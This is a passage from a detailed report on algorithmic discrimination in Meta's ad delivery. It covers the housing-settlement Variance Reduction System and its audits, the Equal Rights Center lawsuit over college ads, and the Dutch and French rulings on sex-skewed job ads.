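VRS isn't given the viewer's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of the person's past behavior on Meta's platforms, which leaves out information that states these characteristics. In simulations, the software used totals for whole batches, not the sex of individuals, to learn which kinds of people to favor when, for example, women had seen too few impressions. Meta acknowledges that the summaries are probably somewhat correlated with sex and race. The system couldn't work without such a correlation, so Meta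 is correcting the skew with the same kind of behavioral data that can cause it.

VRS uses separate models for sex and race, and it raises a bid only if both models' outputs favor raising it. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too many Black people. For a Black woman, the sex model would favor raising the bid and the race model would not. The version of VRS that can also lower bids apparently lowers the bid for her in this case.

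Meta tested VRS on real housing ads for two weeks. When VRS could only raise bids, the share of ads with a variance above 10% fell by 54% for sex and 30% for race. When it could also lower them, the share fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. For example, if 40 in every 100 ads had a variance above 10% for race without VRS, about 18 still would with the version that could raise and lower bids. Imana and colleagues describe the system Meta put into use as doing both.

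### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement sets Meta targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10%, or no more than 5%, so not every ad has to be balanced. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checks the results every four months. The table combines the targets with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

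| Measure | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

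Meta beat every target. Even so, about one in seven of the larger housing ads had a variance by race of more than 10%.

Guidehouse calculated the coverage from Meta's own counts of impressions for each ad and got exactly the same figures as Meta. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the counts were right. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cutoff for estimating race, and that the added noise could sometimes make coverage look better. It concluded that neither problem affected its verdict.

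Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse doesn't run test ads, has no access to Meta's internal systems and isn't told what advertisers pay. Meta also proposed the firm and pays its fees, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice. The settlement lets Guidehouse ask Meta for more information, and the court decides if they cannot agree.

### The same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of VRS on real ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare actual housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They expected the audiences for some of these ads to be heavily skewed without VRS.

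Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The eligible audiences came from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers ran the six ads with three different audiences and measured sex and race separately, which made 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs measured for race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18, VRS brought it below 5%. Variance by sex needed much less correction, because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without VRS.

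The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS. This is somewhat circular, because ads that cluster around their own average will look balanced. But the estimate is credible, because Black users made up 42% of the average audience and about 43% of the listed people Meta could match to accounts. The variance without VRS was also large enough that a small error in the estimate would not change the main result.

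When an advertiser declares an ad as housing, Meta applies VRS and also tries to remove inputs that state protected characteristics from its predictions, as it does for job and credit ads. Comparing the pairs therefore measures the combined effect of both changes. The researchers' test of job and credit ads suggests that removing the inputs achieved little by itself.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it planned to extend VRS to job and credit ads later that year. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair product ad to three audiences under each label.

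| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No label | 60% to 65% |
| Credit or employment | 55% to 60% |
| Housing | 43% to 44% |

Labeling the ad as housing removed nearly all of the skew, while labeling the same ad as a job or credit ad left a variance of more than 10%. This was only one ad, and it had nothing to do with jobs or credit. But the difference between the labels, and the fact that the settlement binds Meta only on housing, give reason to doubt that VRS would correct the freight company's job ad.

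### Fewer people, at a higher price

VRS also reduced the number of different people who saw an ad, by an average of 9.8% across the 36 pairs. Meta noted in its 2023 paper that the pacing multipliers VRS adjusts do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on the competing ads. In this test, though, reaching each person cost 12% more with VRS.

An ad normally wins the auctions where the person is likely to click and rival ads are weak. Judging by the size of the multipliers, VRS makes the ad lose some of those auctions and win others it would have lost, which tend to cost more, so the same budget reaches fewer people.

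Imana and colleagues ran the two copies of each ad to different audiences so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Chance differences between the audiences, or in the competition for them, could therefore explain some individual results, but are less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs.

The loss matters most if it amounts to leveling down, making groups equal by giving the better-served group less, with no gain to the other. Suppose an apartment ad would reach 600 Black users and 400 white users, and half its eligible audience is Black. Meta could correct this by showing the ad to 500 of each or to 400 of each. Both corrections bring the variance to zero, but in the second, 200 Black users lose the ad and no white user gains it.

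The settlement allows either outcome, since it doesn't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Imana and colleagues found leveling down in four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, meaning that fewer people in each group saw the ad with VRS than without it. In a fifth pair, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other did not gain enough to make up for it. They did not publish the same breakdown for the other five ads.

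A fairer distribution of ads can be worth some loss of total reach. In the earlier example of 40 ads, members of one group had a 5% chance of seeing each ad and members of the other had a 2% chance. If the groups are the same size, VRS could give everyone a 3.5% chance, or about 3.15% after a tenth of the reach is lost. The chance of seeing at least one ad would then fall from 87% to 72% for the first group and rise from 55% to 72% for the second. VRS would help neither group if it instead lowered the first group's chance of seeing each ad to 2%, because both groups would then have a 55% chance of seeing at least one.

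### Where the targets fall short

Some criticisms concern the settlement's measures and would apply no matter how well Meta's software worked. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) sets out minimum standards for a fair delivery system and concludes that VRS does not meet them.

The settlement calculates variance from impressions, not from the number of people who see an ad. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. Nothing pushes VRS toward such an extreme result, but cost does push it to keep showing an ad to the members of a group who are cheapest to reach.

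Every ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet them by correcting small ads and leaving some of the largest uncorrected. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target of 81% for race allows 19% of ads to miss the 10% mark. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of those impressions.

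There is no evidence that Meta does this. The Justice Department announced that VRS would operate on all housing ads, and Guidehouse found higher coverage among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. Meta also expects VRS to work better on large ads, because each batch of impressions gives it another chance to adjust. If a batch were 15 impressions, an ad with 15,000 impressions would give it 1,000 chances and an ad with 150 only 10. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so the published figures don't show how VRS performs on the very largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large ads.

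A 10% limit also offers little protection to small groups. If Black people are 8% of the eligible audience and see none of the impressions, the variance by race can be as low as 8%, which is still within the limit. The ad would exceed the 5% limit, but 39% of the larger ads are allowed to.

Finally, VRS balances sex and race separately. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and Meta shows the ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Half the impressions go to women and half to Black people, so both variances are zero, although no Black woman has seen the ad. This resembles Dwork and Ilvento's example, in which an employer's ad reached equal numbers of men and women but missed new mothers.

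### Meta's reasons

Meta argues that there is no settled definition of fairness in ad delivery, and that it had to choose a standard it could measure. It agreed with the government to use the eligible audience as the standard because limits on targeting already prevent advertisers from shaping that audience by sex, age or ZIP code. Meta also chose to correct skews regardless of their cause, since it often can't tell whether competition, predicted interest or chance produced them.

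Meta acknowledges in its paper that the baseline ignores how interested people are in an ad. Employment law, by contrast, takes qualifications into account when comparing groups, and credit law allows for people's finances. Meta asks whether it should show a job ad evenly to two groups when one is much less interested and might otherwise see an ad for a job it would prefer. This objection is stronger for jobs than for housing, because every group needs homes. It also assumes that Meta's predictions measure people's real interests. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads, which would avoid that assumption.

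Meta is also concerned that advertisers might move to platforms that have no such correction. The 12% rise in cost makes that more plausible, but it is a reason to apply the same rules to other platforms as well as to make VRS cheaper.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign using VRS with a simpler method, which split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They made this comparison 36 times, with the same six ads.

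In the vast majority of comparisons, the four campaigns together reached more people in every group than the single campaign did, at a lower cost per person. One likely reason is that each campaign can bid in the cheapest auctions within its own group, while VRS has to override the results of a single combined campaign. These results suggest that Meta could have corrected the skew without losing so much reach.

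Splitting the budget still raised the cost of Corpus and Koenecke's business-grant ads compared with an ordinary campaign. They ran their test on Google Search, so the size of the increase may not apply to Meta, but the result is consistent with budget splitting costing less than VRS and more than no correction.

An equal budget also doesn't guarantee equal impressions if one group costs more to reach. Housing advertisers can't split the budget themselves, because Meta's rules forbid them to target by sex and they seldom know their audience's race. Meta would have to do it for them, which would mean placing individual users in racial groups, something it designed VRS to avoid. Dividing spending explicitly by race might also raise a disparate treatment question, even if the aim were to treat groups equally. Meta notes in its paper that legal limits may rule out some corrections that directly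 use characteristics such as race and sex. Imana and colleagues present budget-splitting as evidence that better methods exist, not as a finished replacement.

### People the platform cannot classify

VRS and budget-splitting both depend on knowing who belongs to which group. When Meta calculates variance by sex, it leaves out impressions shown to people whose sex it doesn't know. For race, it leaves out people whose ZIP code it can't determine or who live in places with too few residents for a good estimate. Guidehouse found that these omissions were too small to affect whether Meta met its targets.

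More people are unclassified by sex on Google Search, where many aren't logged in, and including them weakened the correction that Corpus and Koenecke's agency tried. If the agency had run its click campaign for as long as the original, campaigns aimed at one sex alone would have reached over 4,000 more women than the original did. Campaigns that included unclassified people would have reached only about 400 more.

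The result was different in the campaign that counted further activity on the website. Men originally accounted for 48.6% of its impressions. Campaigns aimed at one sex alone overcorrected, raising men's share to 52.6%. Those that included unclassified people brought it to 49.4%, closer to the agency's goal of an even split. As far as the agency could measure, including them worked better than leaving them out in this campaign but worse in the other.

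All of these percentages leave out the unclassified people. Corpus and Koenecke therefore ran simulations that assumed different shares of men among them, including 50% and 58%. Under most of these assumptions, the split campaigns still came closer to an even audience than the original campaigns.

Misclassification is a different problem, and VRS is more exposed to it because it has to estimate race. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, 65% of an ad's impressions go to white users, and Meta's estimate is wrong for one person in five in each group. The ad's white share will appear to be 59% (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2), so a true variance of 15% will measure as 9% and meet the 10% mark. Imana and colleagues cite research finding that such errors can make disparities look smaller than they are. Nobody outside Meta can measure the effect, because only Meta has the estimates.

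### Does balancing each ad balance the total?

VRS works on one ad at a time, but the argument that missed ads add up is about all the ads a person sees over a year. Balancing each ad doesn't guarantee a balanced total, because eligible audiences differ from ad to ad and landlords choose where to advertise. It would if every ad went to a random and proportionate sample of the same eligible audience.

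Suppose a metropolitan area has 100,000 people in its suburbs, 10% of them Black, and 100,000 people in its central city, 80% of them Black. Everyone else is white, and everyone uses Facebook equally. Eight landlords advertise only in the suburbs and two only in the city, and each ad gets 5,000 impressions with the same racial mix as its eligible audience.

| Area | Ads | Impressions to Black people | Impressions to white people |
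|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 8 | 4,000 | 36,000 |
| City | 2 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 10 | 12,000 | 38,000 |

Every ad has a variance of zero, but the 90,000 Black residents receive about 13 impressions per hundred people and the 110,000 white residents receive about 35. The minimum location radius of 15 miles reduces this gap, because many suburban ads will also cover part of the city. The rule does not remove the gap in areas that stretch much further than 15 miles.

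Small variances can also add up across ads. Suppose that women are half of the eligible audience for each of 100 housing ads but receive 41% of the impressions. Every ad has a variance of 9%, so all 100 meet the 10% mark, but men receive 44% more impressions than women overall. If half of the ads favored women by the same amount, the total would be even. Each ad's variance would still be 9%, because the measure doesn't show which group received too few impressions.

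Guidehouse, the reviewer, could add up impressions across ads to check whether the remaining variances tend to disadvantage the same group. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta gives it the number of impressions shown to each group and the number the eligible audience saw from all advertisers. These totals wouldn't show whether the variances affect the same people, because they don't include individual histories. Only Meta could count how many people in each group saw no housing ads in a year.

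VRS does fix one part of the problem that advertisers cannot. Dwork and Ilvento showed that competition between advertisers can exclude a group even when each of them bids fairly, and VRS takes that competition into account when it corrects an ad's audience. But it does so only on Meta's own platforms, and Meta acknowledges that measuring each platform separately could hide disparities in the wider market, where people look for homes on several sites and offline.

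### After June 27, 2026

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement, and Meta was required to run VRS only until then. The Justice Department's web page about the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December.

A paper that Corpus and Koenecke presented in the last week of June 2026 describes VRS as operating, but they wrote it before the deadline. There seems to have been no public announcement that the two sides extended the agreement, or that Meta decided to keep VRS or switch it off, so it is unclear whether VRS still runs. Meta may have kept it, since the system is already built and the Fair Housing Act still applies to housing ads. But in the 2025 test, VRS had little effect on the ad when the researchers declared it as a job or credit ad, categories to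 which Meta had extended the system voluntarily.

Anyone with a Meta advertising account could check this by repeating the paired test, which would cost about $1,440 for all 36 pairs at the 2025 budgets.

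## Equal Rights Center v. Meta: a claim on behalf of a group

Meta's special rules cover ads for homes, jobs and financial products, but not for colleges, so VRS never corrected who saw a college ad. Yet the choice of college affects the jobs and loans a person can get later. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights nonprofit, sued Meta in a local court in Washington, D.C. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black people and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white people. The center sued on behalf of all Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District of Columbia, without naming any student who had missed an ad.

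### The audit behind the lawsuit

The center relies mainly on an experiment that Imana, Korolova and Heidemann described in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. They adapted the method they had used for Domino's and Instacart. Black students make up 25% of the student body at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public ones, choosing colleges that were fairly easy to get into and offered online, part-time degrees. One pair was Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% are.

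The two ads in a pair ran at the same time for 24 hours, with $50 each and the same audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white North Carolina voters. The researchers inferred viewers' race from their location, as Ali and colleagues had, and ran every pair again with the regions swapped. With three pairs of colleges, this made six runs for each of three sets of ads:

- The first set had nearly identical wording and showed only a logo or campus.
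- The second set used ads the colleges had really run. These mostly pictured Black people for the for-profit colleges and white people for the public ones.
- The third set also used real ads, but replaced the for-profit colleges with three current or former ones that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment.

The table gives one result from each set, as the center's lawyers quote them.

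| Ads | Black share of audience, for-profit or formerly for-profit college | Black share of audience, public college | Runs with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ads | 54.0% | 46.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Real ads | 54.6% | 42.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Real ads, colleges with past legal scrutiny | 52.6% | 44.3% | 4 of 6 |

The public college's ad reached a smaller Black share in all 18 runs. The gaps in the table are 7 to 12 percentage points, much smaller than the 47-point gap between the lumber and taxi ads of 2019. But each ad reached at least 1,500 people, enough for a gap of about three points to be statistically significant.

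Only the gap between paired ads is informative, because the racial makeup of a single ad's audience can change with the list of voters used. In a further check using voters from Florida and North Carolina, the Black share of the audience for one for-profit school's ad was about 52% with one list and 70% with the states swapped.

As in the earlier paired experiments, competition from other advertisers can't explain the gaps, but differences in users' interest might. A Black user may be more likely to know someone who went to Strayer, or to have seen its name before, and so more likely to click. The researchers tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and advertising to people with no particular tie to the colleges' locations, but they acknowledge they could not control for everything.

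They also cite research finding that students at for-profit colleges default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. The center argues that debt and low earnings make it harder to get a mortgage or afford rent. A Black user would therefore be harmed by the ads they see as well as by the ads they don't. But nobody has measured how many people enroll because of a Facebook ad, so the link between the audit and anyone's debts is an inference.

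### Who may sue

A Black student who never saw Colorado State's ad would have trouble suing in federal court, where Opiotennione lost because she could not show a personal injury. But the District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act lets a public interest organization sue for a group of consumers if the organization works partly on consumers' behalf, has a close enough connection to their interests, and represents people who could bring the claim themselves. In *Travelers United, Inc. v. Hyatt Hotels Corp* (2025), a federal judge explained that the District's courts do not require the organization or its members to have been injured.

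Meta argued that the center had not identified a specific consumer or class. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected that argument on July 24, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. She held that Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were a clear enough class, since higher courts there had let organizations sue on behalf of the "general public".

Meta also objected that the center had not said how many Black users in the District had received such ads, let alone enrolled and done worse as a result. Williams treated this as a question about the merits. The center may have to answer it later, and the audit won't help much, because its audiences were in other states.

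Like the court in Liapes's case, Williams had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so she did not decide any facts. A complaint can survive this stage even if the judge thinks the plaintiff is unlikely to win.

### Ads as part of the service

The center's main claim combines the consumer statute with the D.C. Human Rights Act, which forbids places of public accommodation from denying anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services because of race. The act applies even to businesses that have no premises in the District and charge nothing. The center argues that personalized ads are one of the services users receive in exchange for their data, because the ads tell them about opportunities they would not have looked for. On this theory, the harm is receiving a worse service, so no student has to prove that she would have gone to Colorado State. The theory also weakens the reply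 that she could have found the college's website herself.

Meta wanted the judge to apply a different provision, which bans ads that indicate a business will refuse people service. Williams held that this provision did not apply, because the center objected to who received the ads, not to anything the ads indicated. She called the center's claim under the general provision "archetypal".

The center alleges disparate treatment, meaning that Meta selects viewers at least partly by race or by proxies for it. Its lawyers say Meta could infer race from, for example, users' friends, photos and Facebook groups. They also allege that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. Williams found the allegations sufficient without discussing how the center might prove that the delivery software uses any of this information.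 The audit can't prove it because the researchers saw only the resulting audiences, so the center would need Meta's internal records.

The disparate impact claim requires less, since the center has to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. Williams accepted Meta's delivery algorithm as the practice and Black users' greater likelihood of seeing certain ads as the disparity. The center could therefore challenge the whole delivery system instead of finding fault with a single auction, which matters for the argument that small misses add up. Williams did not consider whether Meta could justify the disparity.

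She also rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. Following an earlier ruling by another judge on her court, she held that the law protects a platform only from harms that come from other people's content. The center's suit, like Liapes's, was about who received the ads. The District's highest court had not yet ruled on the question.

### Relevance as a promise

Meta tells users that it wants the ads they see to be "as interesting and useful to you as possible". The center claims that this statement is deceptive if Meta chooses college ads partly by race. The consumer statute does not require proof that anyone was misled. Williams also let this claim proceed.

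The deception claim makes the relevance defense riskier for Meta. If Meta defends the skew by saying that Black users as a group click more on for-profit ads, it comes close to admitting that it judges individuals by their group. But Meta tells users that it infers things about them from other people's activity, and it acknowledged in 2023 that interests and behavior can affect how ads reach different demographic groups. The center's lawyers quote both statements, and a court could decide that Meta has disclosed enough.

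Two 1968 cases, described in David Brody's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025), help the center. In both, the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by not disclosing that they refused to rent to Black tenants. However, those landlords had a definite policy, while the audit shows only a tendency.

### Whether the differences even out

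Brody reports that Meta defends itself by arguing that it gives people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. Neither argument appears in Williams's account of Meta's motion, and Brody paraphrases them without quoting the company.

Differences due to chance even out over many ads, but all 18 runs of the audit leaned the same way. If each run were equally likely to lean either way, that would happen about once in 260,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the pattern, though the runs covered only nine colleges and the pattern may not hold for every college.

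Two groups can also see about the same number of ads but different kinds. Suppose 40 for-profit and 40 public college ads run in a year, each reaches 5% of an audience that is half Black, and the racial shares match those of the plain ads in the table.

| Group | For-profit ads seen per 100 people | Public college ads seen per 100 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 216 | 186 | 402 |
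| White users | 184 | 214 | 398 |

The total numbers of college ads are almost equal, so counting them would not reveal the difference in the kinds of college advertised. That difference persists however many ads run. It is modest for any one person, since white users see 28 more public college ads per hundred people over the year.

Differences in users' interests are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Justice Department tried to rule them out in its housing case. According to the center's lawyers, the government alleged that it had tested 150 housing ads on people living near a town that was 60% Black and another that was 90% white. The users had similar incomes, ages and locations, but Meta allegedly steered ads for homes in the white town toward white users and ads for homes in the other town toward Black users. The government alleged that further tests showed this wasn't because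 users had expressed interest in one of the towns. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for college ads.

### The passengers who were refused

Brody answers Meta's arguments with two Supreme Court decisions on railroads, both under the Interstate Commerce Act, a federal law that forbade unjust discrimination against passengers. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1941), a railroad had forced Arthur Mitchell, a Black congressman traveling first class, to move to an inferior car for Black passengers. Few Black passengers asked for first-class travel, but the Court held that low demand could not justify denying one of them equal treatment. (Brody presents the decision as a ban on segregated cars, but it required only that the accommodations be equal.)

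*Henderson v. United States* (1950) concerned a dining car steward who refused to seat Elmer Henderson, a Black passenger, although a place was empty at the tables set aside for Black diners. The railroad argued that it reserved enough seats for the usual demand. The Court replied that it was no answer to a passenger refused service "that, on the average, persons like him are served".

Brody concludes that Meta can't justify steering ads by race by arguing that relatively few people in the excluded group are interested. The same reasoning applies to a Black user who wants to attend a public college but sees fewer ads for one because similar users clicked on something else. It also counts against the claim that differences even out, because showing an extra public college ad to one Black user doesn't help another who missed it.

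The comparison is weaker in other respects. Mitchell and Henderson asked for a service and knew the railroad had refused it, while a Facebook user doesn't ask for a particular ad. The seat Henderson was refused was empty, but an ad slot holds only one ad, so every user misses nearly all ads. The railroads also sorted passengers openly by race. If Meta's software relied only on each person's clicks, it would not treat anyone according to a racial average, and the precedents would have much less force. The center disputes that the software works this way.

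The center's evidence is also an average. Henderson could point to an empty seat he was refused, but the center can't use the audit to identify a single Black user who would have seen a public college ad if Meta had delivered it evenly. The District's consumer statute may make that unnecessary, but the railroad cases don't.

Neither decision binds a court applying District law. Brody also has a stake in the argument. The article discloses that Brody led the legal team that investigated and developed the center's case.

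### The case in 2026

The case was apparently still pending in September 2026. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the plaintiff, had listed no later ruling or settlement on its case page, *Holding Meta Accountable for Racially Discriminatory Advertising practices*.

A dispute in other cases now threatens the center's right to sue. Facebook's terms require users to bring any claim in California. In June 2026 Meta invoked those terms against the Consumer Federation of America, which had sued it in the District over scam ads. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Meta contends that an organization can't sue in the District for users who have agreed not to sue there themselves. Superior Court judges have dismissed suits against hotel and car rental companies on similar grounds, and two of those cases are before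 the District's highest court.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the companies, argues in *Travelers United, Inc. v. Avis Rent A Car System, LLC* (2025) that organizations can't sue on behalf of consumers who agreed to individual arbitration, in which each consumer takes a dispute to a private arbitrator. The District of Columbia (2026) disagrees in its own brief, arguing that the statute does not require a consumer to be able to sue in the same forum as the organization.

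Meta did not cite its terms when it made the standing argument that Williams rejected. But the District's courts must decide whether an organization has the right to sue under this statute, so a ruling for the companies could end the center's case before anyone examines how Meta delivers college ads. Black users in the District could still sue in California, but they would lose the rule that lets an organization sue for them without showing an injury.

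## The Dutch and French decisions on job ads

In 2025, public equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex. Campaign groups brought the complaints, and neither required a woman to prove she had missed a job. In Washington, a local statute let the Equal Rights Center sue over a similar complaint on behalf of Black users as a group. The Dutch and French bodies can investigate discrimination but can't award damages.

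### What Global Witness advertised

The evidence came from Global Witness, a campaign organization based in Britain. In 2021 it paid to advertise four real vacancies on Facebook in the United Kingdom. According to the personnel news site HRreview, it asked only that the ads go to British adults. It chose link clicks as the ads' goal.

Global Witness ran more tests in 2023, in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India, South Africa and again in the United Kingdom. Its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the Dutch and French ads could be shown to any adult who lived in the country or had recently been there, and that the goal was again to get clicks. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, said the wording and pictures were neutral.

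The table gives women's share of the people who saw some of these ads. Where the published figure is for men, everyone else is counted as a woman. The Dutch and French figures come from a Global Witness announcement published by Ekklesia, a British website. The Indian figure comes from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

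| Country and year | Job advertised | Women's share of audience |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic | 4% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Pilot | 25% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 21% |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% |
| France, 2023 | Pilot | about 25% |
| France, 2023 | Psychologist | 88% |
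| India, 2023 | Psychologist | 39% |

Because every ad in a country had the same targeting, the mix of men and women on Facebook can't explain why the Dutch receptionist ad reached almost only women and the Dutch chef ad mostly men.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Men are a large majority of Facebook's users in India, so an audience that was 39% women may still have had a higher share of women than the pool of people who could have seen the ad. The same problem affects the totals for all six countries, in which men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads and women made up 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads.

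Unlike some American audits, which paired jobs that need the same skills, the tests also don't separate interest from qualifications. Few women are trained mechanics, so a platform that sorted people only by training would also show a mechanic ad mostly to men. Training is a much less convincing explanation for receptionist ads, since many men could do that job without retraining.

In 2021 Global Witness had also submitted British job ads that excluded women or people over 55. Facebook asked the group to confirm that it was complying with the company's discrimination policy, then approved the ads. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. Facebook extended its targeting limits to Europe that December, which left ad delivery as the main issue.

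On June 12, 2023, Global Witness complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights with Bureau Clara Wichmann, and to France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) with the French women's rights group Fondation des Femmes. The groups also complained to both countries' data protection authorities. Meta replied that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender. However, Global Witness had not targeted its job ads by gender.

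### Who has to prove what

*Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 US Supreme Court case that established disparate impact, influenced European law on indirect discrimination, according to *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025).

Under a 2006 EU directive on the equal treatment of men and women at work, a neutral practice that puts one sex at a disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The ban on direct discrimination, by contrast, has only narrow exceptions. A company can discriminate indirectly without knowing it. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch paper on AI and discrimination, points out that an organization remains responsible even if it didn't realize what its AI system was doing.

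Under Article 19 of the directive, the complainant must first establish facts from which a court or other authority may presume discrimination. The other side then has the burden of proving that there was none.

The EU's Court of Justice had developed this approach for cases in which one side held the information. In a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, women earned less than men on average, but employees couldn't tell how the company set their pay. The court held that if the women showed that they earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. An ad auction is similarly opaque, and Global Witness couldn't find out why the chef ad went mostly to men.

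A company can still win after the burden of proof shifts to it. If Meta had produced records showing that 79% of the Dutch users with kitchen experience were men, and that its software had selected people by that experience, it would have had an explanation for the chef ad's audience unrelated to stereotypes. It could then have argued that selecting experienced cooks was necessary.

### The Dutch decision

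The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued decision 2025-17 on February 18, 2025. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, but the Institute ruled on the complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland, the subsidiary that manages Facebook's ads in Europe.

Meta was not the employer for any of the advertised jobs, so the Institute needed another basis for applying equality law to it. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute held that offering job ads to users is a service, and that the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act forbids service providers to discriminate by sex. The Institute therefore did not have to decide whether Meta acts as an employment agency, the question on which the American truckers' charge depends.

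The Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination. It was then up to Meta to refute it.

Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be part of the algorithm. CNN's Carlotta Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute found Meta had not refuted the claim that this can promote stereotyping. Bannor told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that at the hearing Meta had also named age, interests and location (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*).

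Platforms usually defend their ad delivery by saying it shows people relevant ads. That is probably a legitimate aim, but the law also requires the means to be necessary. The Institute held that the algorithm can promote stereotyping unless Meta monitors it and takes countermeasures where needed, so Meta had a duty of care to investigate how much stereotyping occurred and to neutralize it. Because Meta had not shown that it did so, and this lack of evidence counted against it, the Institute did not need to work out how the algorithm chose who saw each ad.

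Meta's conduct elsewhere would also have made necessity hard to argue. Meta says it has worked to rank job ads in the United States and Canada without using profile gender. If it can do that there, it is difficult to see why it would need profile gender in the Netherlands.

The complainants had asked the Institute about indirect discrimination, according to the legal commentary in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. That may explain why the discrimination was called indirect even if the software uses gender itself. The label was also more favorable to Meta, since companies have much more room to justify indirect discrimination than direct discrimination.

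The complaint also covered age. Bannor said the tests had shown job ads going to some age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find age discrimination, possibly because the General Equal Treatment Act does not list age as a protected ground. A separate Dutch law bans age discrimination in work and vocational training, but it doesn't cover services in general.

### The French decision

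France's Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion about sex discrimination on October 10, 2025. By then Femmes Ingénieures, an association of women engineers, had joined the complaint. The authority found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads treats users differently because of their gender and "constitutes indirect discrimination on the basis of sex", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Treating users differently because of their gender sounds more like direct discrimination, but the authority, like the Dutch Institute, classified it as indirect.

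The French rights watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make sure that job ads are shown without discrimination, and gave them three months to report on those measures, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta rejected the decision on November 4, 2025, saying that it disagreed and was "assessing our options", according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Counting from the date of the decision, the deadline passed on January 10, 2026.

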